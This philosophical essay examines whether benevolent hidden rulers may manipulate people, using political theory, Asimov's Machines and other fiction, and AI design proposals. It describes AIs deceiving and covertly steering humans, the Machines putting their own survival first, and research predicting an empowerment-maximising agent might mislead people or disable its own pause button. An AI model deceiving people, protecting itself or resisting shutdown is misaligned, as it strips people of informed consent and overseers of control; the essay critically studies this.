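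### Subjection to a good master

Kant calls paternal government "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is benevolent, because it leaves the subjects with no rights. His main objection is to this loss of rights rather than to bad results. A ruler who treats his subjects as a father treats young children makes them depend on his judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant thinks the state exists to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, and people may then look for happiness however they like.

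Defenders of paternalism often answer that people would agree to some of it. Dworkin gives the example of short interventions to stop a suicide, which everyone might accept because anyone can become depressed. Kant himself says that a law is just if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would refuse at the moment. This passage would not support the planning office in secretly exaggerating the flood risk, because Kant is describing laws, which the people can read, and he applies the test to their rights and not to their happiness. The secret exaggeration is not a law, and it would also fail his separate test of publicity.

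Kant did not extend this independence to everyone. He denied the vote to women, servants and labourers because he held that only a man who was "his own master" could be a citizen, though he admitted it was hard to say who qualified. Much of the population of his ideal state would have lived under laws they had no part in making.

Isaiah Berlin, in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), described how rulers come to present subjection as freedom. The argument begins with the harmless idea that a person is free when she is in charge of herself. A theorist then divides her into a rational "real" self and a lower, impulsive self. Next, someone claims to know what her real self wants better than she does, perhaps because he identifies that self with her nation or class. He can now bully or trick the actual woman and say that he has set her free. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation"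 to equate what she would choose if she were different with what she does choose.

Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he rejected the claim that it then isn't coercion. Conly can meet his objection by admitting that a ban on cigarettes takes away some liberty. A hidden ruler could admit the same to himself, and a wise one may describe the residents' informed wishes accurately. The ruler's best reply to Berlin is that acting on such wishes is often right, as it was with Ron and his pneumonia. But the residents still haven't agreed to move, even if the ruler correctly predicts that they would.

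Philip Pettit gives the most exact version of the complaint about subjection in *Republicanism* (1997), where he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never uses it. Pettit therefore counts a slave as unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he likes all his life, because he does so only with the master's permission. Mill had similarly written that the subjects of a despot who respected all their liberties would still be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

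Pettit later supported this by building on Berlin's claim that a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like his cell. Pettit adds that the prisoner cannot free himself by charming the guard into unlocking the door, either. If both claims are correct, freedom requires that the door would stay open whatever the prisoner or the guard wanted.

Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reject the second claim. They think the prisoner gains some freedom when the guard unlocks the door, though he still lacks the freedom to leave without charming anyone. In their view, freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who is certain to stay kind takes away very little freedom. This seems a reasonable defence of a master who leaves people alone, but it does not help the planning office much, because the office interferes whenever a lie would improve the result, and Pettit counts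 deception as interference.

The defender can say instead that hidden power does not have the usual effects of domination. People who know they have a master watch his moods, flatter him and keep their opinions to themselves. The residents do none of this, because they don't know he exists. That removes much of the misery of domination, so anyone who thinks only experiences matter will find little left to object to. Pettit, though, cares about who has control. If Ann gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, he does not dominate her by refusing to hand it over at midnight, because he is following her instructions. The residents have no such control over their ruler, because they cannot instruct someone they don't know exists.

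Pettit leaves room for one defence of a hidden ruler. He treats non-domination as a goal for the state to promote, so some domination could be justified if it prevented more. A hidden ruler who secretly foiled a military coup might meet that condition, though Kant would reject this trade-off.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that wisdom alone does not give anyone the right to rule. He grants that political questions can have correct answers and that a few people may know them better than everyone else, but his reply to those people is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his view, power over others needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Even a group chosen for its education might share a bias that nobody has noticed.

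The town's vote binds everyone, even though the hidden ruler who influenced it can say that he gives no orders and so needs no authority. Suppose 3,500 residents vote to move after reading the false figures and 2,500 vote to stay. Officials will then make the 2,500 leave, by force if necessary, and will say that the vote entitles them to do so. Noggle notes that manipulation seems to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Here it would undermine the only justification the officials could give a resident who refused to leave.

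Estlund allows for some authority without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded, and he refuses. Estlund argues that because it is wrong of him to refuse, he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. This may be the best precedent for a wise ruler whom nobody chose. A planning office that expected a flood that night could order people out of their homes on the same grounds, but it would have to give the order openly. If the relocation would take several years, the office would have time to ask the residents first.

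## What do stories about benevolent hidden rulers show?

A novelist can describe the parts of a hidden ruler's work that its subjects would never see. The closest fictional match to a benevolent optimiser is a group of computers in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Robots in the book normally obey three laws. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

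### Four small errors

In 2052, four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, one for each region. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People don't have to obey the Machines, but they do because the advice is the best available. Then Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices some minor failures. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are falling short, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. Waste in the Eastern Region is below a tenth of one per cent of output, up from about a thousandth of one per cent in the Machines' first years.

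Byerley rules out machine error and false data. The engineer responsible for the Machines says they cannot make mistakes, although he admits that no human could check, because his predecessors used one computer to design a more complicated one and repeated this ten times. A Machine also rejects any figure that doesn't fit the rest of its data. Byerley concludes that people are disobeying the Machines on purpose. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who resent taking instructions from computers. He plans to outlaw it and to require anyone who wants a senior job to swear that they are not a member.

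Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, points out that the Society's members have all done badly out of these failures:

- Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant. The Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city and never warned him to modernise or merge. He now works for the rival in a lesser job.
- Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of the canal. After a cave-in that killed nobody, the Machine's figures contradicted the ones he had used. He insisted that it had given him a different answer the first time, and resigned.
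- Consolidated Cinnabar, which has at least one member among the men involved, is selling the Almaden mines.
- Five directors of World Steel are members, and Calvin expects them to lose their hold on the industry.

### Calvin's guess

Calvin argues that disobedience cannot explain the errors, because the Machines allow for it. Suppose an executive always makes a tenth less steel than his Machine recommends. If 900 tons would be best, the Machine tells him to make 1,000. The Machines must therefore have intended the bad results.

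She thinks the First Law means something different for the Machines because they work for everyone. It now forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm, whereas an ordinary robot has to protect each human being. The rest of her reasoning has four steps.

1. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
2. The likeliest cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
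3. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake.
4. The Society for Humanity wants to get rid of them, so they quietly remove its members from positions of influence.

Self-preservation was the lowest of a robot's duties, but the Machines put it first, for much the same reason that the planning office wanted to stay in power. Calvin says the Machines still do as little damage as possible, which is why Vrasayana has a new job.

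When Byerley's staff asked a Machine to explain the steel surplus, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin infers that there is an explanation and that people would be worse off for hearing it. Knowing that the Machines were running their future would hurt their pride, and they might resist. She says people might be happier in farming villages or in a rigid caste society. If so, the Machines must take them there, "preferably without telling us", because people think that only what they are used to is good.

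Calvin admits all this is a guess, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. If members of the Society held 5 per cent of senior posts, the chance that four unrelated mishaps would all involve members would be only 1 in 160,000. But Byerley mentions that there have been more failures, and he doesn't explain how he picked these four. Among 200 mishaps, about ten would involve members by chance. Her theory is also very hard to refute, because if the members had prospered, she could have said the Machines were keeping them contented.

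If Calvin is right, a Machine probably gave an engineer false figures for a construction site, and the ground collapsed. Nobody died, and Calvin counts this among the minimal harms, but she doesn't ask how large the risk was.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, gives the Machines a different motive. He describes their errors as "artificial stupidity", meant to make people think that computers are fallible and that humans still have a role. This reading fits the story less well, because visible errors would strengthen the Society's case for abandoning the Machines, the outcome Calvin thinks they are trying to prevent.

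### Wonderful or horrible?

Byerley reacts to Calvin's theory with "How horrible!" Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!", reasoning that there will be no more wars. A March 2026 essay in Deseret News concludes that Asimov leaves readers to decide between the two reactions.

Several critics think he had already decided. Reger, in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, sees the story as the beginning of a belief that humanity needs a central power to make it cooperate, even against its inclinations. Googe (2017) writes that, despite the Second World War, he kept defending technology as a way to prevent conflict. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, reads the Machines as a planned economy that works and the Society as rich men whom the planners humanely push aside.

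Other readers are less comfortable. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* finds anxiety about the loss of human control throughout the story, in tension with the idea that people never had control to lose. The website Asimov Reviews calls the story's future "golden" but complains of a sense of ennui and helplessness.

The hopeful critics are probably right about the author's sympathies, but he did not make Calvin a neutral witness. In the previous story, "Evidence", she says that she likes robots considerably better than human beings. She thinks a robot would make the best possible public official because it could not be a tyrant or take bribes. It would also leave office after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. She believes that Byerley is such a robot. He won an election after hitting a man in public, which the First Law supposedly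 made impossible for a robot, but Calvin suspects that the man he hit was a robot too. Byerley, who finds secret government horrible, may therefore be practising it himself.

COVE picks out Calvin's best argument, that humanity was always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and the fortunes of war, none of which it understood. But farmers can learn to irrigate against drought, whereas the Machines find out who is resisting them and take away their jobs. On Calvin's own account, the Machines will defeat anyone who tries to escape their influence.

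### From each person to humanity

An earlier story in *I, Robot*, "Liar!", is about a robot that deceives people one at a time. It can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. It assures Calvin that a colleague she secretly loves returns her feelings. In fact he is about to marry someone else, and she is humiliated when she finds out. A claim about what is best for humanity over several centuries is much harder to check than a lie like this, so the Machines run less risk of exposure than the robot did.

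Asimov later turned Calvin's guess into an explicit rule. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots adopt a "Zeroth Law" that forbids them to injure humanity or let it come to harm, and that overrides the other three. Clarke quotes a human expert's immediate objection that you can point to a person and see whether you have hurt him, but nobody can see an injury to humanity, which is an abstraction. A telepathic robot answers that it can sense the combined mental activity of everyone on Earth. Even if it can, that wouldn't show that it can tell when those people are better off. Clarke suspects that robots that reason about such abstractions will become good at sophistry.

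The robots then face a larger choice when enemies of Earth plan to make the planet slowly radioactive. Reger recounts that the robots let them, because they expect the survivors' descendants to settle the galaxy and end a long conflict between human worlds. The Machines harmed only a few executives, but they acted on the same principle. A duty to humanity as a whole sets no limit on what an agent may do to particular people if the expected gain is large enough.

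Asimov includes one check on the robots' power. Giskard, the telepathic robot, cannot be certain that he has chosen well, and the doubt destroys his brain. His companion, R. Daneel Olivaw, survives and continues the work with Giskard's powers. Human officials who make decisions on this scale can be just as uncertain without being harmed by their doubt.

### A plan that fails if people know it

*Second Foundation* (1953) gives a reason for secrecy that doesn't apply to the Machines. A mathematician, Hari Seldon, has learned to predict how whole populations behave, and has planned a thousand-year recovery from the fall of a galactic empire. A public Foundation of scientists carries out the plan without knowing its details. A hidden Second Foundation of psychologists, who can read and adjust minds, keeps it on course.

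The psychologists' leader, the First Speaker, asks a student why they have to hide. The student answers that Seldon's mathematics works only on people who don't know its predictions. Anyone who learned the plan would act on that knowledge and upset it, even if they liked where it was going. The First Speaker calls this answer incomplete and adds a more familiar reason, which is that the psychologists expect to govern the new empire and people would fight such a ruling class if they saw it coming. The student's reason concerns prediction, so it could apply even to a ruler with no ambitions.

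By the time of this conversation, the psychologists are no longer secret, because they had to reveal themselves to defeat a conqueror. They put the plan's chance of success at 21.4 per cent and begin a fifteen-year scheme to convince the scientists that the Second Foundation no longer exists.

1. They shape the mind of a newborn girl, Arcadia Darell, so that she will one day reach the conclusion they want.
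2. They provoke a war that the scientists' Foundation will win, so that its people feel able to manage without hidden protectors.
3. Arcadia, now fourteen, tells her father that the Second Foundation is hiding on their own planet.
4. Fifty psychologists let the scientists catch them there, knowing that they face death or prison.

Arcadia's father thinks the victory was too easy. "How can a man know he is not a puppet?" he wonders, and he tests his daughter's brain for signs of tampering. He finds none. But the test detects only the removal of earlier feelings, so it would miss tampering with a newborn, who has none to remove. The hidden rulers had also made sure, through one of the fifty, that he knew about the test.

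The First Speaker says that Arcadia will never know that she was changed and is "all the better for it", since the psychologists made her unusually clever. Like the children born after the planning office's campaign, she has no original preferences to judge the change against.

Reger shows that Asimov eventually grew less fond of both Foundations. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), the hero is asked to choose between their forms of rule but picks a third future, in which all minds share one consciousness. In the sequel, he learns that Olivaw, the robot from *Robots and Empire*, has been guiding humanity towards that future all along.

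### Protection that nobody can refuse

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), called humanoids, hide almost nothing at first. They announce that they have come to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Stoddard notes that this is close to Asimov's laws, yet the results are very different. The humanoids won't let the hero's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces. They forbid people to drive, and even to read novels, which describe unhappy people in danger. Most owners sign over their property in exchange for lifelong service. The hero refuses, and a bank the humanoids control bankrupts his business.

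Part of the difference may come from whom each rule protects. An agent that must guard every person from every harm has to prevent even a burnt finger, which an agent responsible for humanity as a whole can ignore. A collective objective may therefore leave people more everyday freedom while exposing them to larger sacrifices.

Williamson's humanoids turn to covert methods only when open protection makes people miserable. They operate on those who rebel, removing both the urge to rebel and the memory of it. Aberystwyth University summarises this as tranquillisation or lobotomy "in the interests of general happiness". At the end, the hero tells the humanoids that he is perfectly happy because he is afraid they will operate on him too. If the humanoids surveyed their subjects, almost everyone would report being satisfied, and the humanoids could not learn otherwise from people they had altered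 or frightened.

### Rulers who suffer for the secret

Plato's rulers would ideally believe their own noble lie, but the rulers in "The Grand Inquisitor", a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), know the truth and suffer for it. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha a story in which Christ returns to Seville during the Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor, who burned almost a hundred heretics the day before, has Christ arrested and explains to him why the Church no longer needs him.

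The Inquisitor says that Christ offered people freedom, but most of them are too weak to bear it. They want bread, a settled conscience and somebody to obey. The Church has therefore replaced freedom with "miracle, mystery and authority". It lets people sin and promises them forgiveness and eternal life, though he believes they will find only death beyond the grave. Countless millions will live and die happy, while about a hundred thousand rulers will be unhappy because they keep this secret.

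The Inquisitor presents this unhappiness as proof that he acts from love. Alyosha answers that such men simply want power, and that the Inquisitor's whole secret is that he has stopped believing in God. Ivan half agrees, but insists that even one ruler who suffered sincerely would be enough to make a tragedy. Ivan may be right about the sincerity, but a sincere ruler can still be wrong about what people can bear. A man who has burned a hundred people for the common good also has a strong motive to keep believing it was necessary.

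The prisoner never argues back. He kisses the Inquisitor, who lets him go and keeps his opinion.

### People who want what they get

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), neither the rulers nor the ruled are miserable. The World State grows its citizens in bottles, sorts them into five castes and trains them from infancy to like the work and pleasures they will be given. A drug called soma relieves any remaining bad moods. The conditioning is done openly, and students tour the factory where it happens. But the rulers hide anything that would let people compare their lives with another way of living, such as Shakespeare and the Bible, which the Controller Mustapha Mond keeps in his safe.

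In one scene, Mond reads a new theory of biology and forbids its publication. He thinks it brilliant, but it might lead able people to suspect that life has some purpose beyond well-being, such as greater knowledge. He reflects that this is quite possibly true. Mond goes further than Asimov's Machines, which conceal their methods. He conceals a possible objection to his goal, so nobody outside a tiny group can ask whether the State is maximising the right thing.

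B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour, wrote *Walden Two* (1948) to recommend a kind of society that many of Huxley's readers feared. In the novel, about a thousand people live in a rural community founded by a man named Frazier. They work around four hours a day and have plenty of time for music and art. A small, unelected board of Planners decides policy. Children learn self-control through exercises. For example, a child receives a sugar-coated lollipop in the morning and may eat it in the afternoon only if the coating shows that he hasn't licked it.

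A visiting philosopher, Castle, accuses Frazier of despotism. Frazier replies that his methods use reward rather than force, so people do what they want and feel free. Skinner later said that he had let Frazier say things he was not yet ready to say himself. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued for them in his own name. His main argument is that upbringing and surroundings already control everyone, so somebody might as well design those influences well.

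That argument resembles Calvin's remark that humanity never controlled its future, and it has the same weakness. Even if all upbringing shapes people, it still matters who does the shaping and whether anyone can challenge them. Frazier is more open to challenge than Mond, since visitors may question him and members may leave. But members who grew up in the community judge it by tastes that its Planners gave them. In 1967 a small group founded Twin Oaks in Virginia on Skinner's model. It adopted his system of planners and work credits, but later gave up most of his behavioural psychology.

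### A free society that uses one man

In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), artificial minds run most things in the Culture, a rich society where people live almost exactly as they like. The novel has no hidden ruler over a captive population. Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel tempts him to cheat in a match, records him doing it, and blackmails him with the recording. As a result, he agrees to go to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its emperor through an extremely complicated game.

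Gurgeh reaches the final against the emperor, and the Empire collapses. He then learns that the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, had sent him there to bring this about. On the last page, the narrator turns out to be Mawhrin-Skel, who had also accompanied Gurgeh disguised as another drone.

The chief beneficiaries of Gurgeh's journey are the Empire's victims, so the Culture does not treat him paternalistically by Dworkin's definition, even though the journey cures his boredom. Banks also separates two questions that the other stories combine: whether people are free in daily life, and whether they are firmly protected from coercion. The Culture's citizens are very free, unlike Mond's, but Special Circumstances can still blackmail one of them when enough is at stake.

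| Ruler | What it seeks | What it controls | What it hides | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machines | Humanity's good, and so their own survival | Information and options | That their errors are deliberate | Calvin and Byerley, who can only guess |
| The Second Foundation | A stable empire that psychologists govern | Information and desires | Its plan and its existence | Anyone who finds it before it alters their mind |
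| The humanoids | Everyone's safety | Options, then desires | Past rebellions, from those who rebelled | Anyone, until the operation |
| The Grand Inquisitor | Peace of mind for the weak | Information, above all about death | That the rulers have lost their faith | The rulers and their prisoner |
| Mustapha Mond | Stability and pleasure | Desires | Old books and unsettling ideas | A few misfits, whom he sends to islands |
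| Frazier | A contented community | Desires | Very little | Visitors and members willing to leave |
| Special Circumstances | The end of a cruel empire | One man's information and options | Its plan and the drone's real job | Gurgeh, afterwards |

### What a story can establish

A story can show that an arrangement is conceivable. In "The Evitable Conflict", Asimov describes a machine whose duty to protect people leads it to be dishonest with them, without any malice or malfunction. One such example is enough to refute the claim that benevolence guarantees honesty, but it doesn't show how often benevolent agents deceive.

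Stories can also separate objections that usually occur together. Most readers recoil from Mond's rule even though his subjects are happy, so unhappiness cannot be their only objection to covert rule. Comparing the humanoids with the Machines similarly suggests that people mind open control as well as secrecy. These reactions are evidence about what readers value. Mond would answer that readers object only because they grew up in a different society, and no further detail about his own society could prove him wrong.

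A story cannot show that a hidden ruler would succeed or fail, because its author decides the outcome. When the Savage, an outsider, asks Mond why the State doesn't breed only intelligent people, Mond describes an experiment in which the Controllers filled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste. Within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000 of them. This result would be strong evidence if Huxley had not made it up. Skinner could just as easily make his community flourish, and he wrote both Castle's objections and Frazier's answers.

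Authors also choose the alternatives their characters have. Byerley's own plan was to ban the Society for Humanity and purge its members from public life, which makes a few engineered demotions look gentle. Asimov gives him no option of publishing the evidence and letting people debate it. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley recognised a similar fault in his own book. He regretted giving the Savage only two choices, an insane life in the World State or a primitive one in a village, and said he would now add a sane community between them.

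Finally, readers of these stories always learn the secret. They hear Calvin's theory of why Villafranca's figures changed, and they watch the First Speaker boast about Arcadia. Their reactions therefore show what people think of covert rule once they know about it. All of these rulers except Frazier try to keep most people from knowing. Because the deceived cannot give an informed verdict, an informed outsider's reaction may be the nearest available substitute for their consent or refusal, although a defender of secrecy can object that the reader's indignation distorts the verdict, since the deceived never feel it.

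## What could stop a benevolent optimiser from manipulating?

Asimov's Machines deceive people because of a law their makers wrote to protect people, so a good rule does not guarantee that an agent will be honest. Designers have four main remedies. They could count people's autonomy as part of the welfare the agent maximises, or forbid manipulation however much good it would do. They could let the agent steer people only openly, with an easy way to refuse. Or they could let people decide in advance how far it may influence them.

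### Counting autonomy as part of welfare

An agent that maximises *W* will deceive people less often if deception itself lowers its score. If *d* is the harm of deceiving one person, the agent could maximise

*W* − *d* × (number of people deceived)

and would then lie only when the other gains exceed this harm.

But suppose swindlers are about to mislead 100 residents about the value of their houses, and the office can stop them only by lying to 10 bank clerks. The lie reduces the number of people deceived from 100 to 10, so the office's score rises by 90*d*. If designers multiply *d* by ten, the office gains ten times as much from lying to the clerks.

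The designers could tell the office to count only its own lies. It would then leave the clerks alone, but it would still lie to one journalist today if that saved it from telling ten lies next year.

Designers also have to decide how to measure autonomy. Asking people how free they feel would be a mistake. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that people can still feel in control of their actions after something else has started to determine those actions. An agent that maximised the feeling of control could therefore produce it without giving anyone more control.

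In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose measuring what people can achieve. For every goal that a person, Ann, might have, the agent estimates the probability that she would reach it, discounted for delay. It squares these figures, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2 to get her power in bits. If Ann can reach any of four goals for certain, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. If she has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Because the score covers all the goals she might have, the agent gains nothing by teaching her to want less, which removes one of the main reasons for reshaping people's preferences.

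The way the agent combines people's scores also protects individuals better than a simple sum does. If *I* stands for each person's power in bits, then in the simplest version the total is

*P* = −log₂(2<sup>−*I*₁</sup> + 2<sup>−*I*₂</sup> + … + 2<sup>−*Iₙ*</sup>)

If Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, the terms in the bracket add up to 1 and *P* is 0. If the agent takes away Ann's bit, her term alone is 1, so *P* falls below 0 however much power Ben gains.

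In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham noted that an agent of this kind might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would leave them able to achieve less. Suppose that a town's flood pump needs twenty volunteers on a stormy night, and each resident would come only if she thought the crew was short of people. If the agent tells everyone that hardly anybody has volunteered, enough people turn up and the town stays dry. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for misleading people about what others will do, but they are not sure that such deception is undesirable, since the agent would use it only to increase people's total power. They also expect that an agent that believed it was very helpful might disable its own pause button.

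These are predictions from the theory. In the paper's one experiment, a simulated robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way. The robot had no chance to mislead anyone.

Another proposal is to stop assuming that other benefits can make up for a loss of autonomy. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) object to measuring every part of a person's life on one scale, because this implies that a large enough gain in one part outweighs any loss in another. They hold that everyone is entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. If the minimum included an informed vote, no amount of safety from floods could make up for a resident losing it. But an agent that tried to keep as many people as possible above the minimum would push ten people below it to lift a hundred above it. The minimum protects the ten only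 if each of them has a claim that the agent must not violate, even to help others.

### Forbidding manipulation

Robert Nozick made this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a mob that will kill and burn its way through a town unless someone punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. An agent that aims to minimise total rights violations, a goal Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", will punish the man. An agent that treats rights as side constraints will not, because they limit what it may do even when violating them would reduce the total.

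*Bounded Morality* (2026) gives the difference a mathematical form. The agent scores each plan as follows:

- If the plan obeys the rules, its score is the welfare it produces over time, with later welfare discounted.
- If it breaks a rule, its score is −∞.

The agent then picks the best remaining plan. This means that agents may not violate a constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others, as stated in a constitution for a rule-following AI in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). The planning office would therefore refuse to lie to the ten clerks.

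The hundred residents might ask why the clerks' right to the truth matters more than their own. Nozick answers that people have separate lives, and no larger being exists that loses a little through the clerks and gains more through the residents. The clerks would lose something and get nothing in return. The residents do have a complaint, but it is mainly against the swindlers. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that morality is about what happens to people, whoever causes it. The disagreement is over the premise that only outcomes matter, which Nozick gives a reason to reject but does not refute.

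An absolute ban on manipulation is hard to defend when manipulation could prevent a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. Few philosophers think he should let the bomb explode. Some say his manipulation is still wrong to a degree but the lives at stake outweigh the wrong, so he should use an honest method if he has one. Others say manipulation isn't wrong at all in such a case. Nozick himself mostly avoided the question of whether constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe.

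Designers could allow manipulation only if it meets a threshold, such as saving at least 1,000 lives. But an agent that adds up benefits across a whole society could meet this threshold when nobody is in great danger. Suppose a false health scare would get people in a country of 50 million to exercise more, and the benefit to each is worth one ten-thousandth of a life. The total is worth 5,000 lives, so the agent spreads the scare. To prevent this, the threshold would have to count only large losses to particular people. Even then, an agent that examines thousands of plans will overestimate the stakes in some of them, and those plans are the most likely to pass the threshold by mistake.

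Uncertainty causes another problem, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. Almost anything the office says has some chance of misleading someone. If any such chance gives a plan a score of −∞, the office can hardly speak. If the rule instead allows each statement a risk of up to 1 per cent, the office may make a hundred statements with a risk of 0.9 per cent each, and the chance that at least one misleads somebody is about 60 per cent. The usual solution is to forbid only intentional deception. The office may then publish an honest map that somebody might misread, provided it didn't choose the map because people would misread it.

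Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is, so it is hard to say what the rule forbids. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that people associate the word with many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen defines manipulation broadly enough to include much ordinary tact, such as putting an insecure guest at ease, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. A rule against everything he counts as manipulation would make the agent less pleasant to deal with but not much safer.

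Vagueness matters less for an ordinary official, because exaggerating flood figures is manipulation on nearly every account. It matters more for an optimiser, which looks for the most effective plan the rule allows. If the rule forbids false figures, the office can instead fill the town hall with genuine photographs of the worst flood in a century. The language model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment similarly switched from lying to steering users away from booking.

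Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to instead of arguing about the word "manipulation". Designers could then write separate bans on false statements, hidden sponsors and appeals to a particular person's known fears. An optimiser could still find unlisted tactics, so somebody would have to keep adding to the list.

### Steering in the open, with a way out

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of a nudge, think an agent can guide people without forcing or deceiving them. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommend helping people choose what they themselves judge best, while keeping it easy for them to choose otherwise. They also accept a publicity condition like Rawls's, under which a government should not adopt a policy it could not defend openly.

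Pensions are their best-known example. Suppose that 80 of a firm's 100 employees want to save for a pension and 20 do not, and that half the people who need to fill in a form never do. If employees have to sign up, 40 people who want a pension go without one. If the firm enrols everybody and lets them leave by filling in a form, all 80 have a pension, and 10 people who did not want one stay enrolled. Automatic enrolment reduces the number of people with the wrong result from 40 to 10. But the same inertia that justifies the nudge also makes the option to leave less useful than it looks.

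Defenders add that some influence is unavoidable. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. It seems odd to allow an accidental arrangement and forbid the same arrangement when somebody chose it to help people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview. His subway car is so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The rival was going to get bumped anyway, but that does not excuse what Jones did.

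This shows that influence does not become acceptable just because some influence was inevitable, but not that deliberate influence is wrong, because Jones wanted to harm his rival. If he had bumped a passenger clear of a closing door, she would probably have thanked him. The manager who puts fruit at eye level is more like Jones in this second case, provided that the students would be glad of the help. People can also often reduce an influence that they cannot remove. The doctor can give both rates, and the firm can ask each employee to choose on the first day.

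Open steering works less well for collective decisions, because nobody can opt out of the result. Suppose that 2,800 residents firmly want to move, 2,900 firmly want to stay, and 300 have no strong view and tick whichever option comes first. If the office prints "move" at the top of every ballot, the movers win by 3,100 to 2,900. The 2,900 then have to leave their homes, even though every resident was free to tick either box and the office may even have announced what it was doing. If the office alternates the order, the 300 split evenly and the town stays by 3,050 to 2,950. An easy way to opt out protects a person who disagrees with a nudge about her own private choice, but in a vote she also needs protection from nudges aimed at other people.

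In 2025 Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", his word for obstacles deliberately put in people's way. He doubts that anyone can define manipulation exactly, but he thinks a law needs only a definition good enough to pick out the forms that governments should regulate. Such a right would let people complain to somebody other than the agent that manipulated them. Because people do not complain about influence they have not noticed, the right would do little about covert influence unless inspectors looked for it.

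Anderson and colleagues apply the same approach to private advice by proposing an optional well-being mode for language models. Companies would have to publish what each mode aims at. During a long conversation, the model would watch for warning signs such as lost sleep or growing dependence, and could slow the conversation down or ask whether the user wanted a different kind of help. They admit that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and they want outsiders to audit these too.

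To train the model on long-term results, Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users days or weeks later how things turned out, and favouring conversations that lead to less regret. A user may have little regret because she chose well, or because the model persuaded her that she had, so this method needs more protection against manipulation than they give it. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in judging Bob's conversion by what he thinks at the end. Companies could reduce the risk by also checking facts that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether she paid off the debt she had asked about. Anderson and colleagues list manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly limit, but they leave open how to detect it.

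### Agreeing to limits in advance

Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a guilt trip to keep her away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that manipulation can support a person's own decision, though an honest method would still have been better. If Tonya had asked Irving beforehand to do whatever it took, the guilt trip would be much less objectionable.

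The classic model is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder leave similar instructions for their doctors, asking to be treated during a future manic episode even if they refuse treatment then.

Prior consent can also permit some secrecy. People who join a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing it. A town could agree to let officials stage flood drills that residents will at first mistake for real floods. Everyone would know the general rule, so the rule would pass Kant's test even though each drill came as a surprise.

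A whole town cannot consent to being deceived as easily as one person can. If 5,700 residents agree to surprise drills and 300 refuse, the office cannot sound a siren that only the 5,700 will hear, so it must either give up the drills or deceive the 300 who refused. A majority vote may justify a drill that deprives people of an hour's sleep. It is much less clear that a majority could consent on everyone's behalf to ten years of secret influence on what the town's children will love.

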